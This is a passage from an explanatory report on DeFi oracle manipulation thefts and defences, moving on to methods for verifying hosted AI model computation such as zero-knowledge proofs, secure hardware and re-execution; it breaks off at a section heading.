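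The attacker next borrowed dollars and CRO, the currency of Cronos, and spent them on TONIC. Bitquery puts the cost of moving the price at $1.4 million. The loans that BlockSec lists for this purpose come to roughly $5 million. In either case the money was Tectonic's. The price on exchanges rose almost 300-fold in seven minutes by Bitquery's measure, and Tectonic's feed followed in steps. It had stood at about $0.0000000106 at 12:19 and reached about $0.00000208 by 12:49, nearly 200 times as much. (TRM gives a rougher figure of 100-fold in about 20 minutes.)

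At 12:49:39, one transaction emptied all nine of Tectonic's lending markets, taking $120.4 million. That was almost 400 times the value of the TONIC traded in the previous week.

Other traders, mostly bots, did not bring the price back down in time, although arbitrage should have made the attack harder. The attack took eleven minutes and several transactions, one of which failed and had to be resubmitted, and anyone could see the price moving. Bitquery found 638 trades by 236 addresses in one TONIC pool within 17 minutes, and only three of those trades were the attacker's.

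### Undoing the theft

Cronos runs on at most 100 validators, the nodes that produce its blocks. They agreed to stop the chain at 14:32:47, which was 103 minutes after the theft and 83 seconds after the attacker sent the last batch of money to Ethereum. The validators then restored the chain to its state just before the attack and restarted it about nine hours after the halt.

The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports the results of Cronos's post-mortem. The rollback reversed $111.2 million of the theft but also erased 1 hour 54 minutes of everyone else's transactions. Another $9.19 million had already left for other blockchains, where a vote on Cronos has no effect. The attacker also got back the $5 million deposit, because it had arrived before the point to which the validators restored the chain.

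Tectonic's pools had their funds back afterwards, so its depositors probably did not bear the remaining loss. Bridges, which take a payment on one chain and pay out an equal amount on another, may have borne it. If a bridge had paid the attacker on Ethereum, the matching payment on Cronos would no longer exist. Cronos said in September that it was still reconciling its records with exchanges and bridges.

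Many people disliked the remedy. White notes in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* that Crypto.com, which launched Cronos, controls many of its validators, and that critics saw the halt as proof that the chain was not really decentralised. They have a point, because a small group that can reverse a theft can also reverse a payment it dislikes, although without such a group the attacker would have kept $111.2 million.

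Because of the rollback, published figures for this theft differ by a factor of twenty. Early reports gave $75 million, which Bitquery traces to analysts who counted the stablecoins in one wallet and missed $44.7 million in a separate contract. BlockSec's weekly table lists only the roughly $6 million then known to have escaped, for a total of $22.7 million across that week's five attacks. With the full $120.4 million, the week's total would be about $137 million. TRM used the $75 million figure to rank Tectonic third among price-manipulation attacks. Tectonic would rank above Mango by the amount borrowed, but far below it by the amount finally lost.

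The type of attack is uncertain as well. BlockSec labels both the Moonwell and Tectonic attacks as price manipulation. But the trick with transferred tokens exploited a flaw in the contracts' bookkeeping, and Hall and Stieger list "donate function" attacks under logic. The attacks belong partly in each group, which a table with one column for the cause can't show.

### A lender with no oracle

A platform might try to avoid these problems by doing without a price oracle. Ajna, a lending platform, does not use one. Its lenders choose the price at which they will lend against a type of collateral, and the contract derives a reference price from how their deposits are spread across those prices. On 28 August 2026, between the Moonwell and Tectonic attacks, somebody took about $775,000 from seven of Ajna's pools.

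BlockSec describes a complicated attack on an Ajna pool that lent a token form of ETH. The attacker deposited about 49.34 ETH at a price far above the market, then borrowed almost all of it back against nearly worthless collateral. The contract still recorded the full deposit, although almost no money remained behind it. When the attacker's second loan went into liquidation, Ajna used the recorded deposit at full face value to pay off debt. The attacker eventually withdrew the good collateral from the second loan, and the other lenders were left with the unpaid first loan.

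BlockSec classes this as a flaw in business logic, which is fair, since the developers could have written a check on the deposit's real value. But the contract failed because it relied on a false valuation. Without an outside oracle, it still needed a valuation, and it calculated one from numbers that its own users could change.

### Forged approvals and deceived signers

Many contracts rely on signed messages instead of reading a market. They accept a message, such as a price or a change of settings, if it carries the right signature. An attacker must either make the contract accept a signature that the signer never gave or get a real signature onto a bad message. Two thefts from 2026 show the difference. Both involved approvals rather than prices, but a contract that accepts signed prices relies on the same kind of check.

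The first was a forgery. Rain makes software for cryptocurrency-backed payment cards, and several card companies used an old version of one of its programs on Solana. The program held each customer's money and required approval from Rain's administrator before transferring control of an account to somebody else. On 28 August an attacker got past this check and took about $1.1 million. Avici and Tria, which had 2,321 affected customers between them, suffered most of the loss.

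BlockSec explains that the program relied on a standard Solana service to verify signatures. The program checked that the service had reported success and read the signer's name from the request. But a request can point the service to a signature stored elsewhere. The attacker put the administrator's public key in the request and pointed the service to a signature made with the attacker's own key. The service correctly reported that this signature was valid, so the program accepted the request as signed by the administrator, who had not signed anything.

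Each part of the check was accurate on its own, but nothing ensured that the key the program read was the one the service had tested. This was a fault in the program, since better code would have prevented the theft.

The attackers at Drift had genuine signatures. A multisig, an account that acts only when several people sign, controlled the platform's settings. According to TRM, the attackers deceived signers, and Drift had moved to a form of governance with no timelock, the waiting period that lets others notice and object before a change takes effect.

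The attackers also created their own collateral, called CarbonVote Token. They put a few thousand dollars into a pool for it on the exchange Raydium and traded it with themselves at about $1 until it had a plausible price history. Drift's oracles treated it as a real asset. On 1 April 2026, the attackers took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes.

No change to the signature check would have helped Drift, because the check only verifies that a person's key produced the signature. It cannot establish whether the person understood what they were signing, or whether a thief was holding the key. The price history had a similar weakness. It accurately recorded trades that had happened, but the same people were both buyer and seller.

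### Tampering with the source

Prediction markets depend on facts that blockchains don't record. A user buys a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and the rules name a source for the outcome. On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, the source can be a news report, an official statistic or a website. Anyone who can change that source can decide who gets paid without altering the contract or moving a price.

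The clearest known case involves the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington that publishes a daily map of the fighting in Ukraine. Polymarket used the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture particular towns. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, around the time bets on the town came due. The institute later confirmed that somebody had made an unauthorised edit, which its staff had removed. It did not say that betting was the motive, but the timing strongly suggests it.

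In a second, less certain case, the French weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police in April 2026 about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket had been using the sensor's readings to settle bets on the temperature in Paris. If someone did tamper with the sensor, the case would closely resemble the invented example from the Bank for International Settlements, in which one party to a bet on the temperature bribes the oracle. The difference is that no bribe would have been needed, because the oracle could have passed on the sensor's false reading accurately.

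A false map or temperature reading is also harder to notice from the blockchain than a false token price. A price that rises 200-fold in half an hour leaves a record of unusual trades, while a temperature reading that is two or three degrees too high looks like normal variation in the weather.

### Authentic, unaltered and false

Engineers usually ask whether data came from the source it names (authenticity) and whether anyone changed it on the way (integrity). A program can check both using signatures, if it verifies them properly. Most of the data in these cases would have passed both checks.

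| Case | Did the data come from the expected source? | Did anyone change it on the way? | What was wrong with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango Markets | Yes | No | One trader's purchases had set the price |
| Tectonic | Yes | No | The attacker's purchases had pushed up the price |
| Drift, token price | Yes | No | The attackers had traded with themselves |
| Drift, approvals | Yes | No | The attackers had deceived the signers |
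| Rain | No | Does not apply | The administrator had approved nothing |
| War map | Yes | No | Somebody had edited the map before the market used it |

Rain is the only case in which the data failed the test of authenticity. In the other cases, the data was already bad when the source published or signed it, so a better signature scheme would have made no difference.

The war map was simply false, since it showed an advance that had not taken place, but the token prices are harder to classify. The TONIC price in Tectonic's feed was more or less accurate as a record of recent trades, because at 12:49 on 30 August people really were paying about 200 times the usual price. Tectonic, however, used it to estimate how much money it could get for the attacker's collateral if the attacker never repaid. The price was far too high for that purpose, because the collateral on record amounted to about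 two-thirds of all the TONIC in existence, and there were no buyers for that much at anything near the reported price.

In the earlier worked example, a lender valued 500 tokens at a spot price of $4,000 each, or $2,000,000 in total. If the lender had sold them into the same pool at that moment, it would have received only $1,000,000, because each sale lowers the price for the next. The $4,000 price was accurate only for a very small trade at that instant, but the lender used it to value the entire deposit.

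## Which DeFi defences have been tried, and how well did they hold?

A lender that values deposits at the spot price relies on one market at one instant. Developers have tried to reduce that dependence by taking prices over a longer period or from more sources. They have also tried to limit the losses from a false price and to give people time to object to it. Most of these defences stop the attack they were designed for, but they make the oracle slower or give someone control over it.

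### Averages over time

A time-weighted average price (TWAP) spreads the reading over a set period. Keeping every past price on a blockchain would be expensive, so the oracle contract stores only a running total, as *Ormer* (2024), a proposal for a different kind of price oracle, explains. If a(t) is the sum of the prices in every block up to block t, the average over the last L blocks is

TWAP = (a(t) − a(t − L)) ÷ L

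Say a token trades at $100 and L is 150 blocks, which on Ethereum covers 30 minutes. In a quiet half-hour the total grows by 15,000, and 15,000 ÷ 150 gives $100. If the price is ten times too high, at $1,000, in one of those blocks, the total grows by 15,900 and the average is $106, which is only 6% too high.

Averaging the price over time makes flash loans much less useful to an attacker. The contract records the price once per block, after the last trade, so a borrower who moves the price and moves it back within one transaction does not affect the average. A borrower who leaves the price distorted has to repay the loan before the average has moved at all.

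In the third version of its exchange, Uniswap switched from this ordinary (arithmetic) mean to a geometric one, which multiplies the 150 prices together and takes the 150th root. A single very high price then counts for less:

| Price in one block out of 150 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the true price | 6% too high | about 1.5% too high |
| One-tenth of the true price | 0.6% too low | about 1.5% too low |

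The geometric mean protects lenders better against inflated collateral, but it is more sensitive to a price that is briefly far too low, which is the error that costs borrowers their deposits.

The averaging window also has to be long enough. Zellic's *TWAP interval too short*, part of an audit of the investment service Beefy, criticises a 60-second average, which covers about five blocks. One block at ten times the true price would raise even a geometric mean over that window by 58%.

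A longer averaging window makes the price more out of date. If a token falls from $100 to $50, a 30-minute arithmetic average is still about $83 ten minutes later. A lender with a collateral factor of 75% would lend $62.50 against a token worth $50, even though nobody had manipulated the price.

### Two blocks in a row

*TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes two ways to move an arithmetic-average TWAP that cost less than holding the price away from its true level for the whole window. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to hold the price there while arbitrageurs pushed it back in every block, so doubling the window would double the cost.

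The first is to put the whole distortion into one block. ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022) gives the example of a 100-block average and a true price of 1. To report a price of 2, an attacker can hold the price at 2 for 100 blocks or push it to 101 for one. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give a formula that shows the saving. Multiplying the price in a constant-product pool by r costs

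cost = D × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

where D is the money in the pool. (In the earlier worked example D was $1,000,000 and r was 4, which gives the same $500,000.) Holding the price at 2 for 100 blocks costs about 12 times D, and one block at 101 costs about 8 times D. The first cost grows in proportion to the window, but the second grows roughly with its square root, so lengthening the window buys less safety than people had thought.

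Nearly all of that cost is money lost to arbitrageurs. Mackinga and colleagues also found that someone who produces two consecutive blocks can shut the arbitrageurs out by distorting the price in the first block and reversing the trade at the start of the next. This makes manipulation orders of magnitude cheaper.

Until September 2022, Ethereum's block producers competed in a computing race, and none could be sure of winning the next block. Ethereum then moved to proof of stake, in which validators deposit money and the network selects the producer of each block minutes in advance. ChainSecurity estimated that a validator with 0.15% of the deposits, a share then worth about $35 million, would get two blocks in a row once every 62 days on average.

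Uniswap's own researchers thought the danger was smaller. In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*, Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022) calculated what it would take to raise a 30-minute average price by 20%. With an arithmetic mean, one block at 31 times the true price is enough, but a geometric mean requires one block at 1.2^150 times the true price, which is more than 700 billion. Moving the price that far in Uniswap's main ETH/USDC pool would have taken about $709 billion. But the requirement fell to $978 million if the distortion could last for two blocks, and it kept falling with each extra block. Large validators get runs of consecutive blocks fairly often. *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS* reports that the lending platform Euler moved several markets from TWAPs to prices from Chainlink, a network of operators who fetch prices from outside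 the blockchain.

There has been little evidence of the attack since. In *Does multi-block MEV exist?*, Stichler (2025) examined about 4.3 million slots (the 12-second intervals in which Ethereum can add a block) from September 2022 to May 2024. MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from deciding the order of transactions. Specialist firms called builders assemble most blocks and bid to have theirs used. A builder who had prepared a manipulation in one block would need to win the next at almost any price. But runs of blocks by the same builder were rarer than expected by chance, and average bids rose only from about 0.05 ETH for single blocks to 0.08 ETH for runs of nine.

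Stichler saw no sign of deliberate multi-block strategies. The data covers bids, not oracle prices, and leaves out private agreements and about a tenth of blocks, so it could miss a rare attack. Still, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026), published in October, also describes these strategies as "not yet exploited at scale". One likely reason is that a builder who distorts a price may lose the next block's auction to a rival, who then takes the profit. Stichler warns that some proposed changes to Ethereum would remove that risk for the builder.

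The costlier failures have been simpler. At Mango and Tectonic, the market price really did stay high, and averaging prices over time offers limited protection against that. If the price stays at 200 times its usual level for five minutes, a 30-minute arithmetic average rises 34-fold and a geometric average about 2.4-fold. The geometric average is far better, but the increase is still more than most lenders could absorb.

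A median price over time would be harder to manipulate than a time-weighted average price (TWAP). *Median prices as alternative to TWAP* describes an oracle that takes the middle price in a time window, so a distortion has no effect unless it lasts for half the window. For the same reason, the oracle would take half a window to register a real crash.

### Several sources

Many oracles collect prices from several sources and report the median. Suppose five sources price a token at $99, $100, $100, $101 and a false $300. The mean is $140, but the median is $100. If a second source also gives $300, the prices might be $99, $100, $101, $300 and $300, and the median rises only to $101.

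Taking the median of several price reports works as long as fewer than half of them are false. At least half the reports are at or above the median and at least half are at or below it, so each group includes at least one honest report. The median therefore stays within the range of the honest reports. An attacker who controls three of five reports can set the price.

The guarantee depends on how many reports are false, whether or not the sources are honest. If all five services copy one exchange, a trader who moves the price there makes all five reports false at once. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, concludes that medians help only when feeds are "independent, timely, and hard to manipulate together". It also lists shared cloud infrastructure and shared reporting committees as ways nominally separate sources can fail together.

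When an oracle takes its prices from pools on a blockchain, one can calculate how much money an attacker needs to manipulate it. For example, an oracle might take the median price of a token from five pools, two holding $10 million each and three holding $1 million each. Quadrupling the price in a pool costs an attacker half as much money as the pool holds. If every pool counts equally, the attacker needs to manipulate only the three small ones, for $1.5 million. If pools are weighted by the money they hold, the attacker needs to manipulate a large pool and two small ones, for $6 million. Müller and colleagues prove that weighting by money is the best choice for a median, whatever the size of the distortion.

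They find that a mean weighted in the same way costs more to move slightly, because every pool affects it, but can be vulnerable to large distortions. Once a pool's price passes three times its true level, each further increase costs less than the last, so one badly distorted pool can move the mean a long way. *From Means to Medians* (2025) likewise finds that neither is best in every case, because the best choice depends on how much of a manipulator's cost is fixed and how much grows with the distortion.

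If arbitrageurs keep the prices in all the pools equal, the attacker in this example has to move all five, for $11.5 million, whether the oracle uses a mean or a median. The total amount of money in the markets then matters more than the formula. This makes obscure tokens easier to manipulate, because their markets hold less money, and they also tend to have fewer price sources. *ACon²* (2022) notes that minor coins don't attract Chainlink's operators, and gives the example of Inverse Finance, a lender hit by the manipulation of a coin Chainlink didn't cover.

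Some oracles also discard reports that are far from the rest. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) gives the example of ignoring any quote more than 0.3% above the median, and warns of serious distortions if the market moves and the oracle's price does not. In a fast market, this kind of filter can discard the first report of a real price change because it looks like an outlier.

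### Limits on jumps

A contract can limit how much its recorded price changes in a short time. Adams and colleagues suggest limiting each update of Uniswap's oracle to about 2.5 times the previous one. If no distorted block can count for more than 2.5 times the true price, an attacker needs 30 of them to raise the 150-block geometric average by 20%. They calculate that a validator with 30% of Ethereum's deposits would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing that many in the window. If a token's price really did rise tenfold, the oracle would take a few blocks to catch up, which seems a minor drawback. Hacken's *Uniswap v4 truncated oracle* describes a version of this limit as an add-on for Uniswap v4.

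Tighter limits are harder to get right. Harvest Finance's 3% check failed because each round of the attack stayed within it. In *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations*, Deng, Du and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed tolerance cannot work when the sums are large. They propose a tolerance that depends on the amount, to limit the profit from a single transaction. This would have made each round against Harvest less profitable, but it doesn't limit the total profit from many transactions.

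A circuit breaker suspends an oracle's price. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, combine one with a time-weighted average price (TWAP), secure hardware for the servers that supply prices, and faster network settings. They tested the TWAP and the breaker in a Python simulation on one computer. The simulated pool held 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, so one ETH cost $2,000. An attacker sold 50 ETH into it, and the spot price fell 55.56% to $888.89. The TWAP stayed within 5% of the true price. The gap between the spot price and the TWAP exceeded the breaker's 10% limit, so the oracle stopped supplying prices.

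The result is correct but not very informative, because simple division shows that any arithmetic average of 12 or more blocks keeps a one-block error of 55.56% below 5%. A real crash would be a harder test. Spot prices would also move more than 10% away from the average, and the breaker would cut off the price just when the lender needed it to liquidate bad loans. *Defending the Peg* (2026), which tried a TWAP with several sources in a stablecoin scenario, also reports that the combination mitigated the attack.

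The framework includes a program that searches contracts for weaknesses before anyone attacks them. Xiong and colleagues ran it on 52 vulnerable contracts and 108 sound ones. Their percentages imply that it caught 48 of the 52 and wrongly flagged five of the 108, so it classified 94.38% of the contracts correctly. They sometimes call this figure "precision", but precision is the share of warnings that are justified, which was 48 out of 53, or about 91%.

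### Delayed prices

MakerDAO, which lends a stablecoin against deposits of other tokens, delays each new price by an hour before its contracts use it. The delay stops an attacker from profiting within one transaction and gives people time to notice a false price.

The disadvantage of a delay is that the contract always uses an old price. Deng and colleagues simulated a one-hour delay with past Chainlink prices for ETH. The delay reduced the error at one moment from 12.6% to 7.79%. But during another period of about 54,000 blocks (roughly eight days) of ordinary trading, it raised the largest error from 3.29% to 15.25%.

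An outdated price can harm lenders or borrowers. After a sudden fall, the old price is too high, so the lender lends too much. If the market then recovers, the low price arrives an hour late, and the contract may liquidate a borrower whose collateral is already sufficient again. Deng and colleagues measured price errors, not liquidations, so their figures measure borrowers' exposure to this harm but not how many suffered it.

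### Safety margins and caps

A lender can also assume that prices will sometimes be wrong and keep enough collateral to survive it. How large an error can a given collateral factor, c, absorb? In the worst case, the oracle overstates the collateral by a fraction e and understates the debt by the same fraction. The collateral still covers the loan at true prices only if

c × (1 + e) ÷ (1 − e) ≤ 1, which means e ≤ (1 − c) ÷ (1 + c)

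Deng and colleagues built a tool, OVer, that works out such limits from a contract's source code, including contracts too complicated for a one-line formula. For simple lenders, the formula gives nearly the same answers:

| Lender | Share it lends | Largest safe error, per Deng and colleagues | Price source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | 67% | 20% | Uniswap |
| Compound | 70% | 17% | Chainlink, checked against a Uniswap average |
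| Morpho | 83% | 9% | Chainlink |
| dForce | 85% | 8% | Chainlink |

They compared these limits with ETH prices from the most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022. The largest deviation was 13.9% on Chainlink and 42.48% on Uniswap. For six of the seven protocols, the margin was too small at least some of the time. These deviations are gaps between price updates, so they are closer to an upper limit on the error than to the error itself. But ETH is one of the most heavily traded tokens, and deviations are presumably larger for smaller tokens.

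A lender could advance only about $40 on a $100 deposit if it wanted to survive an error of 42.48%. Few borrowers would want such a loan, and Deng and colleagues make the same point in more general terms.

Caps limit how much of a token the platform accepts. In the earlier worked example, the trader deposited 500 tokens at a false price of $4,000. With a cap of 100 tokens, the loan would have been $300,000 against collateral worth $100,000. The trader would have gained $200,000 from a distortion that cost $500,000. But a cap on tokens does not limit the loss if the price can keep rising, because the permitted loan rises with it. The platform also needs a ceiling on the dollars it will lend against the token. The cap must also count every token that affects the calculation, which Moonwell's did not.

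Platforms can also require a token to have a large market before they accept it, which can greatly raise the cost of moving its price. Adams and colleagues calculated that adding about $1.24 million to Uniswap's ETH and USDC pool, spread over a very wide range of prices, would raise the money needed for a two-block attack by around $360 billion. But the people who supply a pool's money can withdraw it whenever they like, and traders lose interest in tokens. A platform that checks the market only when it lists a token can end up like Tectonic, which still accepted TONIC when hardly anybody traded it. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* recommends tying collateral requirements and borrowing caps to how reliable the price currently is. This seems right, although somebody then has to measure that reliability.

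### Reports that anyone can dispute

Some facts have no market price to average. UMA runs an oracle for questions such as who won an election, and Polymarket uses it to settle bets. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, which Cryptonewz (2025) reports as $750. The answer becomes final unless somebody objects during a challenge period, in which case holders of UMA's token vote on it. UMA's *Managed proposers* puts the share of disputed answers at about 1.3%, so token holders rarely have to vote. That figure shows only that few people objected, and an undisputed answer can still be wrong.

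In March 2025 the vote itself gave the wrong result. Polymarket users had bet $7 million on whether Donald Trump would accept a deal over Ukraine's minerals before April. Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that the market settled as "yes" although there was no agreement, and that a large token holder helped to defeat the challenge. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a researcher, Vladimir S., who said this holder used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote. This is one person's allegation, and even if it is true, other holders must also have voted "yes", because a quarter of the vote isn't enough to win. Polymarket admitted that the market had settled too soon, but stood by the vote and refused to refund people who had lost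 money by correctly betting on "no".

The challenge system had worked up to that point, because somebody noticed the bad answer and disputed it, but the final decision was weak. UMA's next reform mainly changed who could propose answers. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the oracle that Polymarket could manage, and it passed on 6 August 2025 (The Block, *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*). In markets that use the whitelist, only approved people can now propose answers, and approval requires a record of recent proposals (UMA, *Default Proposer Whitelist*). This should prevent some premature answers. But anyone can still dispute an answer and the token holders still make the final decision (UMA, *Managed proposers update*), so a similar vote could happen again.

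Honest voters can't settle every question either. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace that the contract required (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The next month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

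This method is of little use to lenders. Bettors can wait for a challenge period to end, but a lender that waits that long for a price has the same problem as MakerDAO with its one-hour delay.

### Stopping the chain

When every other defence has failed, the people who run a contract or a blockchain can halt it, but they usually act too late to prevent the theft. The thefts at Drift and Tectonic were over within minutes.

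Stopping Cronos trapped most of Tectonic's money there, and the rollback then recovered it, which no other defence managed in that case. But the rollback also harmed other users, whose transactions it erased. People who had sold a token owned it again, whatever had happened to its price, and borrowers who had added collateral to avoid liquidation lost that protection. Nobody could fix these positions on Cronos until the chain restarted hours later, while prices on other exchanges kept moving.

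## What do today's proofs of AI computation establish?

DeFi's defences all deal with the price a contract receives, because the blockchain already ensures that the contract runs correctly. An AI company's customers don't have that assurance about the model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that the client of a hosted language model gets only text. The client can't tell which model wrote it, or whether the company compressed the model more than it advertised or cut the answer short. Much of the research on verified AI has therefore focused on checking the computation.

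### From a model to equations

A neural network's computation is mostly multiplication and addition. Each unit, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Suppose a neuron receives 5 and 4, has weights 3 and −2, and turns negative sums into zero. Its sum is 3 × 5 − 2 × 4 = 7, which is positive, so it outputs 7. A zkML system has to prove billions of steps like this one.

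The prover first replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use fractions that the chip rounds, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds them. The same prompt can therefore give different answers on different machines, and one changed word can alter everything after it. Solberg's system, Sable, fixes every rounding step in advance.

The prover then writes the steps as equations. For the neuron above, with s for the sum and y for the output, they are

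s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

(s, y) is a row of table T

The table lists the correct output for each permitted sum, so the prover doesn't have to express "turn negatives into zero" as an equation. Sable uses one table of about 67 million rows for all such checks.

Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime number p, so only the remainder after dividing by p counts. If p were 101, then 7 and 108 would be the same number, and a dishonest prover could use 108 as the neuron's sum. Sable's prime is about 2.13 billion, and Solberg adds limits that keep both sides of every equation below it. (The OpenVM bug also came from a missing limit.)

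The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights before anyone sends a prompt. In Sable, this commitment is a single hash, and if the model is open, anyone who has downloaded it can recompute the hash. The prompt is either public or has its own commitment. The prover runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to those too, so that it can't change them later. Running a 32-billion-parameter model on a long text produces about 600 billion of these values, too many for the computer's memory, so Sable works through the model layer by layer.

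Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the verifier relies on random numbers. A standard trick for matrices shows why this works. Suppose a prover states that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares

C r with A (B r)

which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two sides will differ, except with a probability of at most 1 in p. Sumcheck, the method behind Sable and several other systems, uses random numbers to combine a huge number of equations, round by round, into one claim about the committed values. The random numbers come from a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, so the prover cannot know them in advance. Solberg puts the error at 2^−103, or about 1 in 10^31, if the hash function behaves like an ideal random one.

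Someone who checks such a proof doesn't have to trust the company that ran the model, but still has to trust the mathematics, the verifier's code, and whoever told them that the published hash belongs to the model they wanted.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024 zkLLM, an early system for language models, could prove runs of models with up to 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) has since timed zkLLM on its own hardware, and Solberg gives figures for Sable and FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. Lengths are in tokens, each typically a word or part of one.

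| System | Model | Length | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | 33.6 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 47.8 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | about 220 seconds, at 111 tokens a second |

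FlashProve's model requires less computation than its size suggests, because each token uses only about 16 billion of its parameters. Long texts take disproportionately more time. Sable takes 253 seconds for four separate texts of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds for a single text of the same total length, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones in the same text.

The first zkLLM run took 341 times as long as running the model without a proof. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as plain inference, and proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents in rented computing time. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, since Solberg measured Sable against his own whole-number version of the model.

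Other tools are further behind. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that EZKL, a general-purpose zkML toolkit, could not handle layers more than 512 numbers wide on a machine with 64 GB of memory. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has layers 768 numbers wide. Extra processors don't always help. *zkComposer* (2026) found that another system, zkGPT, stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads on a machine with 192 cores.

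The systems also prove different things. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices between likely next tokens and the rule for when to stop. Solberg says that FlashProve by default proves only the single most likely next token after a passage, and that a reply the company cut short would pass as a complete one. Solberg is a competitor, but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and with hiding the model's weights. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to leak those of a closed model, so it suits open models.

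Both systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of a model. On one standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Many of these differences may be harmless, because two words can be equally good. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. But if a company serves the original model and proves the whole-number version, the proof may cover an answer that the customer never received.

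Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, looked for 20 methods of monitoring, checking and restricting AI models in the products of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that none of them offered a zkML product as of September 2026. Ansari put zkML in a category roughly five to ten years from deployment because proofs for the largest models were orders of magnitude too expensive. That estimate now looks too pessimistic. By November, one of the four companies had a working prover for a model with 401 billion parameters, although it was a research system and still some way from a product.

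### Trusting a chip

Secure hardware avoids most of this overhead because the chip simply runs the model. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the software they expected.

The customer then has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key or interfered with the chip while it was running. The cloud company is best placed to try either, because it has the machine in its building, and it is often the party the customer is worried about. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the security basis of this method as trust in the hardware vendor and platform, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on cryptographic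 assumptions.

Secure hardware is mature enough for heavy use elsewhere. Allen and colleagues report that builders use it to help assemble nearly half of Ethereum's blocks. But of the four vendors Ansari examined, only Google came close to offering it for AI models. Google rents out secure machines but does not run its own model service on them in a way that customers can check. Amazon also has secure hardware but does not use it for its model service. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required secure hardware.

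An attestation made when the machine starts covers only the software. Linking a particular answer to a particular prompt and set of weights requires a separate certificate for each answer, and none of the four vendors sold such certificates.

### Running the model again

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, its output can be checked by repeating the run. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats the run only when somebody objects, much as UMA's oracle holds a vote only when somebody disputes an answer.

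The customer's request specifies the model, the type of chip, the software versions and the random seed. An operator who has put up a deposit (a stake) runs the model. The operator then publishes the request and the answer in encrypted form, with a signed receipt containing their hashes. Anyone can challenge the result for a fixed period. If someone does, a committee of other stakeholders decrypts the request inside secure hardware and runs the model again. The result stands if at least two-thirds of the committee get exactly the same bytes as the operator. Otherwise the operator loses its stake.

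This takes little computation because most runs are never challenged, but it requires trust in several parties. Alves and colleagues assume that honest participants hold at least two-thirds of the stake and that the secure hardware works. One honest replica is enough to detect fraud, as they write, but the committee has to settle the dispute, and dishonest members with more than a third of the votes could get an honest operator punished. Somebody also has to check the results, because a false result becomes final if nobody challenges it.

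EigenAI's committee has an easier job than UMA's voters, who had to decide whether a deal over Ukraine's minerals existed. The committee only has to decide whether two files are identical.

Alves and colleagues suggest using the system for AI judges that settle prediction markets. The request can include a hash of any documents the model reads, so that the committee reads the same ones. If such a judge had settled the bets on Myrnohrad from the altered war map, every honest committee member would have run the same model on the same map and confirmed the wrong answer.

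### Checking a few neurons

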